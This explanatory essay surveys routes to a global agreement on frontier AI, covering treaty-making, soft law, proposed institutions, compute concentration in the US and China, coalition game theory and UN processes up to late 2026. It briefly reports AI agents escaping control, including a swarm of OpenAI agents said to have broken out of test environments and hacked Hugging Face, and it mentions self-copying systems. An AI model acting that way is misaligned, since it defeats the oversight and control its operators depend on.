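# Routes to a global agreement on advanced AI, and the precedents for each

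## What would a global agreement on advanced AI be, and where could it start?

A global agreement on advanced AI would set common rules for the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and those that developers are about to build. Governments often call these systems frontier AI. No such agreement existed in December 2026. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to set up a multilateral framework with independent oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

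The case for an agreement rests on two observations. Harm from a powerful AI system is not confined to the country that built it, as break-ins by AI agents showed in 2026. And a government that restrains only its own developers loses ground to rivals who carry on. Those rivals also benefit from its restraint without exercising any themselves, which economists call free-riding.

### What the rules could contain

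Proposals range from duties that require almost nothing of a government to ones that would put foreign inspectors in its data centres. Incident reporting is about the lightest duty. States tell one another when an AI system has caused harm or escaped its operators' control, and nobody has to build anything differently. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of that September's UN meetings, covers a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

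A more demanding agreement would set common tests. Every developer would run the same evaluations, for example of how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, and regulators would accept each other's results. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). An agreement could also ban particular uses or behaviours without restricting the underlying systems. Guterres wants action against weapons that make their own decisions. A ban on a behaviour might forbid anyone to run a system that copies itself onto outside computers.

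Heavier rules reach the development of the systems themselves. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a rule begins to apply, so that a developer whose model passes it must add safeguards, or stop. Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model at all. At the far end stands an international agency with powers of its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what chips could do to enforce such rules, lists several proposals from this end. Belfield's has four parts:

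- national regulation that scales with computing power
- an International AI Agency on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites
- a Secure Chips Agreement on the model of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to build frontier AI

Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button", with caps on the computation used for training, licences for chips and a register of who owns them. All of these depend on tools, such as meters on the chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, that according to the survey are not yet good enough for a government to rely on. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful, and argue that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and release frontier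 AI. The two positions may be compatible, since auditing a company's procedures is different from metering its chips.

Such packages can be compared by their participation, which is how many of the states that matter join, and their depth, which is how far those states must depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper agreements usually attract fewer states, because states are more willing to sign rules that require little or no change.

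Some policy areas also gain more than others from international governance. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas on four criteria: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape a rule by moving, whether some states lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to fit together. It rates incident monitoring, model evaluations, risk management protocols, oversight of companies that rent out computing power, and labels for AI-made content as strong candidates. It gives lower or mixed ratings to data privacy, the origin of training data, bias, and the distribution of chips. The rating for chips seems at odds with the heavy proposals, most of which start by tracking them. Part of the explanation may be that those proposals aim to stop development past some point, and a gap in one country would defeat that aim.

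### Who would run it

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early and often-used statement of the institutional options, written by eleven researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. It sorts the jobs an international body might do into four models, each with precedents in other fields.

| Model | Task | Precedents | Main weaknesses |
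|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the science and build agreement among experts | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin research to draw on; political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); IAEA; Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering | Standards lag behind the technology; states need a reason to join |
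| Frontier AI Collaborative | Build or buy frontier AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Dangerous abilities may spread along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers and computing power for work on safety | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion project ITER | Companies may refuse access to their models; talent leaves the places where it is most useful |

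The Governance Organization is the model closest to an agreement that imposes duties. Its monitoring could be light or strict. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. An international body could check whether each state has adopted the right regulations and enforces them, roughly as ICAO does for aviation. Or inspectors could visit large data centres, as IAEA inspectors visit reactors. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to be harder to reach as the monitoring became stricter.

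They also looked for ways to make joining attractive. States could refuse to import AI from countries the organization has not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions ICAO has not certified. Access to frontier models or computing power could be limited to members.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a later and much more demanding proposal. It is a draft treaty, with commentary, against building AI that far exceeds human ability before anyone knows how to do so safely. Its parties form a coalition under an Executive Council. A technical body maintains the limits on AI research, development and deployment, with divisions for tracking chips, verifying how their owners use them and controlling research. The commentary contrasts this with the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow,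 which left verification to the two parties. Ho and colleagues had treated such high-stakes arrangements as a distant case, in which states would fear both that others would cheat in secret and that inspectors would learn their own secrets.

Few scholars want to copy all of an existing body's design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, cites many who argue against doing so. One difficulty it reports is that states share no view of AI's dangers comparable to the common reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima.

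### How states make a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law once they consent to it. Treaty-making commonly begins with a mandate, a decision by a body such as the UN General Assembly that opens negotiations and sets their subject. A narrow mandate can exclude the hardest questions before negotiations begin. Negotiations end with adoption, the formal act that settles the text.

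Whether one state can block a treaty's adoption depends on the voting rule. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the general rule as the consent of all the states taking part. A conference convened specially to make a treaty can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many negotiations instead require consensus, so one objecting state can stop a decision.

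The next step is signature. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that where a treaty requires ratification, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process and obliges it in good faith not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies, usually after domestic approval, which in the United States requires two thirds of the senators present. A state that did not sign in time can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Some treaties also let a state enter a reservation, which exempts it from a particular provision.

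Even then, a treaty binds no state until it enters into force, and after that it binds only the states that have consented to it. Treaties among many states commonly require a set number of ratifications before they enter into force, and some require that particular kinds of state be among those ratifying. This can take years. The 1969 Vienna Convention, which contains the rules for treaties, entered into force in January 1980.

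Amending a treaty takes the same formalities as making it, and if the treaty has no rules for amendment, every party must consent, according to the United Nations guide. This is a serious drawback for AI, since a threshold that made sense at adoption could be out of date before the treaty entered into force. One remedy is to start with a framework convention that sets aims and procedures, then add specific duties in later treaties called protocols. States did this for the ozone layer, with the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

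### Soft law, and how it hardens

Many agreements between governments never go through these steps. Soft law consists of declarations, standards and codes that guide conduct without being legally binding. It is quick and needs no ratification. A government can sign it without asking its legislature, and can later ignore it without breaking the law.

A document's legal status depends on whether the parties meant to create legal obligations, not on its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development states aspirations.

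Soft law can become binding in several ways. If states generally follow a declaration and come to treat doing so as a duty, it can become customary international law, which binds without a treaty. The United Nations guide cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which its drafters did not intend to be binding but whose provisions later became so. States can also write a declaration's content into a treaty, as they did with much of the Universal Declaration in the two human rights covenants of 1966. Or they can put a standard into their own legislation. Ho and colleagues note that many states adopt the Financial Action Task Force's standards without being full members, because they see it as in their own interest. But a standard that few powerful actors want to follow can stay non-binding indefinitely.

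### Six starting points

A route, in what follows, is a starting point for an agreement together with the way it is meant to widen to the whole world. Six are in play:

1. All states negotiate a treaty at the United Nations.
2. The United States and China make a deal that others then join.
3. A coalition of willing states adopts rules for its members and admits more over time.
4. A regional law spreads abroad, because companies apply it everywhere or other states copy it; when the law is the European Union's, this is the Brussels effect.
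5. AI companies adopt rules of their own, which legislatures later turn into law.
6. Bodies that already exist, in fields such as aviation, nuclear energy or technical standards, take on AI within the powers they have.

The routes differ first in who has to act. The UN route needs many governments to act at once, the second needs two, and the fifth can start without any. In September 2026 a group of company executives signed an agreement, focused mainly on self-regulation, at a meeting that President Donald Trump had called.

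The legal force of the first step varies just as much. A regional law binds companies in its market from the day it applies, but places no obligations on foreign states. A treaty binds states only after ratification. Company rules aren't binding until a contract or statute makes them so. A deal between two great powers, or within a coalition, could be binding or non-binding, and the choice is a good indication of how much the parties trust each other.

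The routes also differ in how they widen. A UN treaty involves the whole world from the start and has to deepen its commitments later. The other routes mostly begin with fewer participants and have to gain members through the pull of a market, pressure from powerful states or imitation. Ho and colleagues saw a risk in starting with a club of like-minded countries, which decides more easily but may find it harder to enlist the rest later.

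### Why two countries count for more than the rest

According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. Very few of the delegations that mentioned it represented a country where anyone trains frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. A strict treaty ratified by every state except these two would leave more than four fifths of that computing power uncovered.

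The Chinese figure is less certain. A year earlier, the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put China's share at 15%, the United States' at about 75% and the European Union's at 5%. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. The training of leading models is even more concentrated. The commentator Dror Poleg charted Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated computation.

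The AI industry is more concentrated in the United States than in China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of capable developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. Washington would therefore have to enforce a rule on a handful of companies, while Beijing would have to enforce it on a much larger and more scattered group.

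The United States has a seven-to-one advantage in computing power, but its consent to a halt probably depends on China's. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind the American frontier, so an American government that accepted a halt by itself could expect to lose its lead fairly soon. American consent could depend less on China's if Chinese chip production falls further behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

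Treaty drafters can account for this by naming the two countries, or the states with the most computing power, in the clause on entry into force. The treaty then cannot take effect without them, which also gives each of them a veto.

Other governments have some leverage. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the Netherlands and Japan control exports of the machines that chipmakers need. Taiwan is not a UN member, so a count of member states leaves out one of the places that matter most. The Paris Peace Forum memo argues that mid-sized economies could build competitive models by pooling computing power, data and talent, and reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the big two.

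The concentration also applies only to the newest systems. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs a billion dollars to train today would cost ten million in four years, which many governments and companies could afford.

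## What can past agreements tell us about one on AI?

None of the six routes has yet led to a global agreement on advanced AI, so most of the evidence about them comes from other fields. People who propose inspectors usually cite the IAEA, and those who propose tightening rules in stages usually cite the ozone treaties. The value of such a precedent as evidence depends on how closely its problem resembled the one posed by AI, and on how people chose it.

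### Which features have to match

Five features largely determine how hard an agreement is to reach and keep. One is the number of actors, since every government or company whose restraint the agreement needs can refuse it. Two countries hold most of the world's AI computing power, which makes agreement easier, but neither government does most of the AI development. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments develop and guard nuclear weapons themselves, whereas private companies lead in AI and the US government has less control over them.

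Agreements also differ in how much countries lose by complying. Giving up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray propellants that destroy ozone, was fairly cheap because reasonable substitutes existed. A government that halts frontier AI has no substitute, and much of what it loses is civilian value, the third feature. Nuclear warheads have little civilian value, while McNamara expects AI to improve medical treatment and green technology.

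Visibility of cheating matters because states hesitate to restrain themselves if rivals could carry on unnoticed, and a training run in a data centre is harder to see from outside than a missile silo. The last feature is speed of change. CFCs stayed the same while diplomats negotiated over them. But McNamara notes that AI takes heavy investment at first and much of it is then fairly easy to copy, so more actors can develop it while the talks go on.

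A precedent that differs from AI can still be useful if we know whether the problem it addressed was harder or easier. Success on a harder problem would be strong evidence that an AI agreement is possible, and failure on an easier one would be strong evidence against it. Success on an easier problem, which probably describes the agreement to protect the ozone layer, is much weaker evidence. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists what made the ozone problem easier than it looked: a harm that everyone could understand (skin cancer), scientific agreement on causes and remedies, available substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries.

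Nuclear arms control is harder to judge as a precedent. It involved fewer actors and weapons with little civilian value, but it was central to national security. McNamara complains that people draw on it too selectively. The full record includes the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States left in 2019, and New START, in which Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

### Why the famous successes are a biased sample

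Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, puts the number of international environmental agreements at around 3,600. Debates about AI draw on a handful of them, which are well known mostly because they worked. The count also excludes negotiations that never produced a text. Some fields have very few agreements to study. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, counts essentially two global climate agreements, Kyoto in 1997 and Paris in 2015, and turns to theory for that reason.

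*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains why even a complete list of treaties would mislead. Other scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, had observed that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They blamed violations on vague wording, weak administrations and events outside governments' control, and so thought that help and openness work better than sanctions.

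Downs and colleagues agreed that states usually comply with treaties, but not that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. The paper describes a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three quarters. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without checking whether the orchestra that rehearses less has switched to easier pieces.

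A deeper treaty, meaning one that requires countries to change their behavior more, makes cheating more tempting, so it takes a heavier punishment to deter it. In a numerical example from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, and each responds to a violation by suspending the deal. Suspension for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

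Their cases mostly fit. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The second agreement, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. We can learn very little from good compliance with such terms. In trade, the rules did become more demanding, and enforcement became stronger too. Members of the old trade agreement, the GATT, authorised retaliation only once, while at its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), authorisation is automatic unless every member objects.

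The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, was ambitious but had no such backing. Japan systematically violated it, and one of its cruisers was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of the violations and did little about those it knew of.

The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are the awkward cases, because they made deep cuts without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the treaties may have changed less than they appear to have. That may well be right, but it exposes a weakness in the whole argument. A treaty's depth is measured against a guess about what states would have done without it, and a determined critic can adjust that guess until almost any deep treaty looks shallow.

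The practical lesson for AI holds despite this objection. If every frontier developer kept an agreement in its first year, we would need to compare their behavior with the year before to see whether the agreement had changed it.

### What 224 evaluations of treaties found

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and others spent ten years on a synthesis of quantitative research into what treaties achieve, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. By Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties among more than two countries. To compare results as different as trade flows and child labour, they converted each one to a Z-statistic, which expresses an effect relative to its uncertainty. They then pooled the results by field and tested which features of a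 treaty were associated with larger effects.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them.

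Outside trade and finance, the team compared four ways of getting states to comply: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, which includes financial sanctions and expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Effects also seemed to shrink as more countries took part in the negotiations. Treaties made through economic bodies such as the WTO had measurable effects, while those made through UN agencies had no measurable effects. These findings count against the UN route and against an AI agreement that consists only of reporting. However, effects were larger when researchers measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force, so the negotiation itself may change behaviour, even if the resulting agreement is weak.

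There are good reasons to be careful with these results. The evaluations cover 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, as with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, there are few non-members to compare with members, so this kind of statistics works poorly. The average effect in a field can also be close to zero even if one of its treaties was very successful. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024), which Hoffman and Poirier co-wrote, credits that environmental treaty with preventing millions of cases of skin cancer, cataracts and other illness.

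Self-selection is the more serious problem. It came up again in the published reviews of Böhmelt's *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (2025), which links better-performing environmental organisations to cleaner air in their member countries. A referee doubted that the link was causal, because states choose to join environmental treaties and those treaties set targets that states can meet. This kind of selection makes a treaty look more effective than it is, so the poor results for most fields are more striking. Human rights treaties may instead look less effective than they are, if governments with bad records sign to improve their image.

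The finding on enforcement has the same weakness. States may accept sanctions mainly where they already want the rule followed, in which case enforcement is partly a sign of commitment as well as a cause of it. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This conclusion goes further than their evidence supports, though it agrees with the argument of Downs and colleagues.

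### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Trade treaties do better, perhaps partly because members can withhold the benefits from outsiders. A country that stays out of a trade agreement doesn't get the lower tariffs, but one that stays out of an agreement to protect the ozone layer still benefits from that protection. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models this second kind of problem and leaves trade agreements aside.

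In the model, identical countries each decide whether to join a treaty. The members then choose what is best for them as a group, and they keep their word. Each outsider does what is best for itself.

Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that restrains itself loses 5 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. A country that restrains itself alone loses 5 and gains 2, so it won't do it. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 20 and loses 5, for a net gain of 15. Every country would prefer that to the 0 it starts with, but none can get there by acting alone.

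Two countries wouldn't cooperate, because each would receive 4 and pay 5. With three members, each receives 6 and pays 5, for a net gain of 1. None of the three leaves, because the other two would then stop cooperating and the country that left would get 0. A fourth country wouldn't join, because it already gets 6 without paying and would net only 3 (8 minus 5) as a member. The agreement is therefore stable at three members. Each member gains 1 and each of the seven outsiders gains 6, for a total of 45 out of a possible 150.

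Barrett argues that a threat to end the treaty unless all ten countries take part isn't credible here. If one country walked out, the other nine would get 13 each by continuing and 0 each by carrying out the threat, so they would meet again and continue.

In general, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here, 5 divided by 2 is 2.5, so the coalition has 3 members. Large coalitions are possible, but only when there is little to gain. In one of Barrett's examples, each country's restraint costs it 149 and gives every country 1. All 150 countries can then hold together, because a single departure would wipe out the gain for the rest, but each ends up better off by only 1. A treaty also had little to add on ozone, but for a different reason. Barrett calculated that a ban was worth so much to industrial countries that each would have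 wanted one even if nobody else acted. The treaty was needed to bring in poorer countries and to stop production from moving to states outside it.

A penalty changes the result. Let every member impose a loss of 0.7 on every outsider, at no cost to itself.

| Members already in | Next country's payoff if it joins | If it stays out, no penalty | If it stays out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.9 |
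| 4 | 5 | 8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 | 11.7 |

With three or four members, a country still does better by staying out. Once five have joined, the next country does better by joining (7 against 6.5), and the advantage grows with each new member until all ten have joined. *Earth stewardship*, which draws on Barrett's work, describes this kind of change as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, where a country wants to join as long as enough others do.

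A coalition of three countries is also stable, so the penalty alone doesn't expand it to five. An entry-into-force clause can, because the first countries take on no obligations until a fifth has ratified. Barrett suspects that most such clauses serve to coordinate countries in this way. He also notes that the Montreal Protocol penalized outsiders with trade restrictions, while the Kyoto Protocol had no penalty for them.

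It is optimistic to assume that members lose nothing by penalising outsiders. If penalising each outsider lowered a member's payoff by just 0.13, the sixth country would stay out and the tipping point would move from five members to six. Penalised outsiders might also retaliate.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, all ten countries are equal, so any three of them are enough. In AI, countries are very unequal. If three states without large data centres restrained themselves, nobody would be safer, but the United States and China could achieve a lot together.

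An agreement on AI could be easier to reach if it needs only two countries. In Barrett's model, two countries can always cooperate, provided that joint restraint leaves both better off. But the leader and the follower may value a halt differently, since it can keep the follower in second place. Side payments might compensate the country that gains less. Harstad's models leave out unequal countries and side payments, but he finds that coalitions can grow beyond the usual three members when members invest in technology and choose how long their agreement lasts.

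The other large omission is that one country could win the race. In Barrett's model, countries outside the agreement benefit from the members' restraint and do them no further harm. But a country that keeps building frontier AI while everyone else stops might gain a decisive lead. In the last row of the table, the final holdout gets 11.7 outside and 15 inside, so it will stay out despite the penalty if a lead is worth more than 3.3 to it. The members may then find that they gave up frontier development and became less safe, which could lead them to leave the agreement too.

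A race also undermines punishment that depends on future rounds. In a second version of Barrett's model, the countries face the same choice repeatedly, and a cheater can return to good standing by restraining itself for a round while the others don't. This punishment works only if there is a next round and the cheater still needs the others.

All this assumes that winning the race would benefit the winner. If governments came to believe that the winner would lose control of what it had built, they would see a lead as a liability, and each would have reason to stop as long as the others did. So the dispute over the dangers of advanced AI also bears on whether an agreement is feasible.

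Barrett assumes, too, that everyone can see who is exercising restraint. For AI that is still in doubt.

### Six tests for every route

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about each route and its precedents. A route is unlikely to do well on all of them, because agreements that require more of states tend to have fewer members.

- Participation: do the states that matter join, above all the United States and China?
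- Depth: how much does the agreement really change? The fairest comparison is with developers' existing practice and plans, since a new law may only write down what companies already do.
- Speed: how long does it take from the opening of talks until the first duties apply to the developers concerned? A signing ceremony doesn't stop this clock.
- Verification: can the parties detect a serious violation early enough to respond, and would they respond? The United States did badly on both counts under the Washington Naval Treaty.
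- Durability: does the agreement survive a change of government or a quarrel between great powers? The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records.
- Acceptance by states that build no frontier AI: do they regard the rules as legitimate, and do they get something out of them? Most countries are in this position, and some could host data centres for developers who want to escape the rules. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues count equity, including an inclusive negotiation, among the reasons for the Montreal Protocol's success. IISD's *State of Global Environmental Governance 2025* reports that structures set up decades ago increasingly look ill-equipped to meet developing countries' needs.

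## Could the United Nations negotiate an AI treaty among all states?

A majority of UN member states could open negotiations on an AI treaty at any time, and the United States could not stop them. But the United States could refuse to join, and a treaty without it would not cover most of the world's AI computing power. So the UN route depends on whether talks started by a majority can produce a text that the most reluctant powers accept. The UN has tried this on autonomous weapons, cybercrime and human cloning, with very different results.

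### How the General Assembly opens negotiations

The General Assembly can provide a mandate and a place to negotiate a treaty, but it can't make law for its members. Its resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's internal affairs. A government submits a draft resolution to one of the Assembly's six main committees, each of which includes all 193 member states. If the committee approves the draft, the members vote again in plenary. On most subjects, a resolution needs only a simple majority, not counting abstentions.

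That first resolution, or a second one on procedure, also sets the subject, deadline and voting rule for the negotiations and decides whether companies and campaigners may attend. States fight hard over these terms. The UN's current bodies on AI deal only with non-military uses, so a treaty mandate that copied their scope would leave out military AI.

The voting rule determines how many opponents it takes to stop a text. If 150 states vote, 75 can block it under a simple majority rule and 51 under a two-thirds rule, while under a consensus rule a single state can. Committees that may vote usually look for consensus first, since a state that loses a vote has no duty to sign the result. But the possibility of a vote gives a lone objector a reason to compromise, because the other states can adopt the text without any of the changes it wanted.

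The Assembly can also adopt a text by vote after consensus has failed. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at its final conference, and a few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 passed by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state took part. A majority can produce a treaty this way, but it can't make the states whose conduct the treaty addresses take part.

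### What the Security Council could add

The Security Council can bind every member state without signature or ratification. A decision needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or impose a general duty on all states. It imposed such a duty in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every government to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The Council could use the same power to require all states to report serious AI incidents. Unlike a treaty, such a rule could apply to all of them at once.

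The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council could not impose a rule on either of them. It could still be very useful for extending a rule that both have accepted to all other states. Some of those states might resent fifteen governments legislating for 193, as some did over Resolution 1540.

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026, which the Center on International Cooperation reports was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's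 remit.

At the meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). He also called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common testing standards. But the meeting was a briefing, which is meant for hearing speakers, not making decisions.

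### What the UN had built by December 2026

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, by consensus, on a draft from the United States. One clause, quoted in Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. This is milder than the express ban on such applications that the UN's human rights office recommended in 2021. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity, also without a vote. The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution.

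The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024, as an annex to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future. It is soft law. Its main result on AI was a commitment to set up two bodies, which the Assembly created in August 2025.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence but may not prescribe policy. It resembles the Commission on Frontier AI proposed by Ho and colleagues. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In a preliminary report in July 2026, the panel stressed the urgent need for guardrails, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). In September it described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments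 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This came about two months after the event, which is quick by UN standards, and gave governments without their own AI experts an account from neither OpenAI nor a rival power.

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all states. It held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after months of consultations. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN office for digital technologies, lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

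- AI could do much for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must count throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to convene them.

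Few, if any, governments would reject the first three points. None of the four limits frontier AI or requires testing it. The co-chairs were summarising a discussion, so even these points do not commit the states that took part.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes this to a tension in any universal process, since including everyone gives the result legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas. Even if they fully succeed, the Assembly would have to adopt a separate mandate to start treaty negotiations. Its review of the Compact, due in the session that begins in September 2027, would be a natural time to do so.

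### Who wants a treaty

The United States opposes global governance of AI. At the Security Council meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). He wanted governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices. A year earlier, he had told the Council that his government "totally" rejected centralised control and global governance of AI (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, 2026, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*).

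The refusal is part of Washington's strategy to set standards in practice, by getting other countries to adopt American technology. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* cites the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which described many international efforts as burdensome and increasingly subject to Chinese influence. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the administration was still discussing responses to certain security threats with its allies, although it was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Such talks are still some way from negotiating a UN treaty.

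American policy could change again. The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first AI resolution in 2024, then rejected global governance of AI in 2025 under a different president. A negotiation lasting several years would span another presidential election, which could help or wreck the talks.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council he wanted stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. China risks little by taking this position as long as the United States makes a binding treaty unlikely. We cannot tell from his remarks what limits China would accept on its own developers.

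Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, and that international dialogue must be between governments and run by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. A consensus rule would give Russia a veto over an AI treaty, although it has little frontier AI of its own.

European governments want international rules but disagree about where to make them. France urged states to write the rules together within the UN. Britain planned to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a single set of global standards. Finland and Norway launched their own call for control of frontier AI two days before the Council met.

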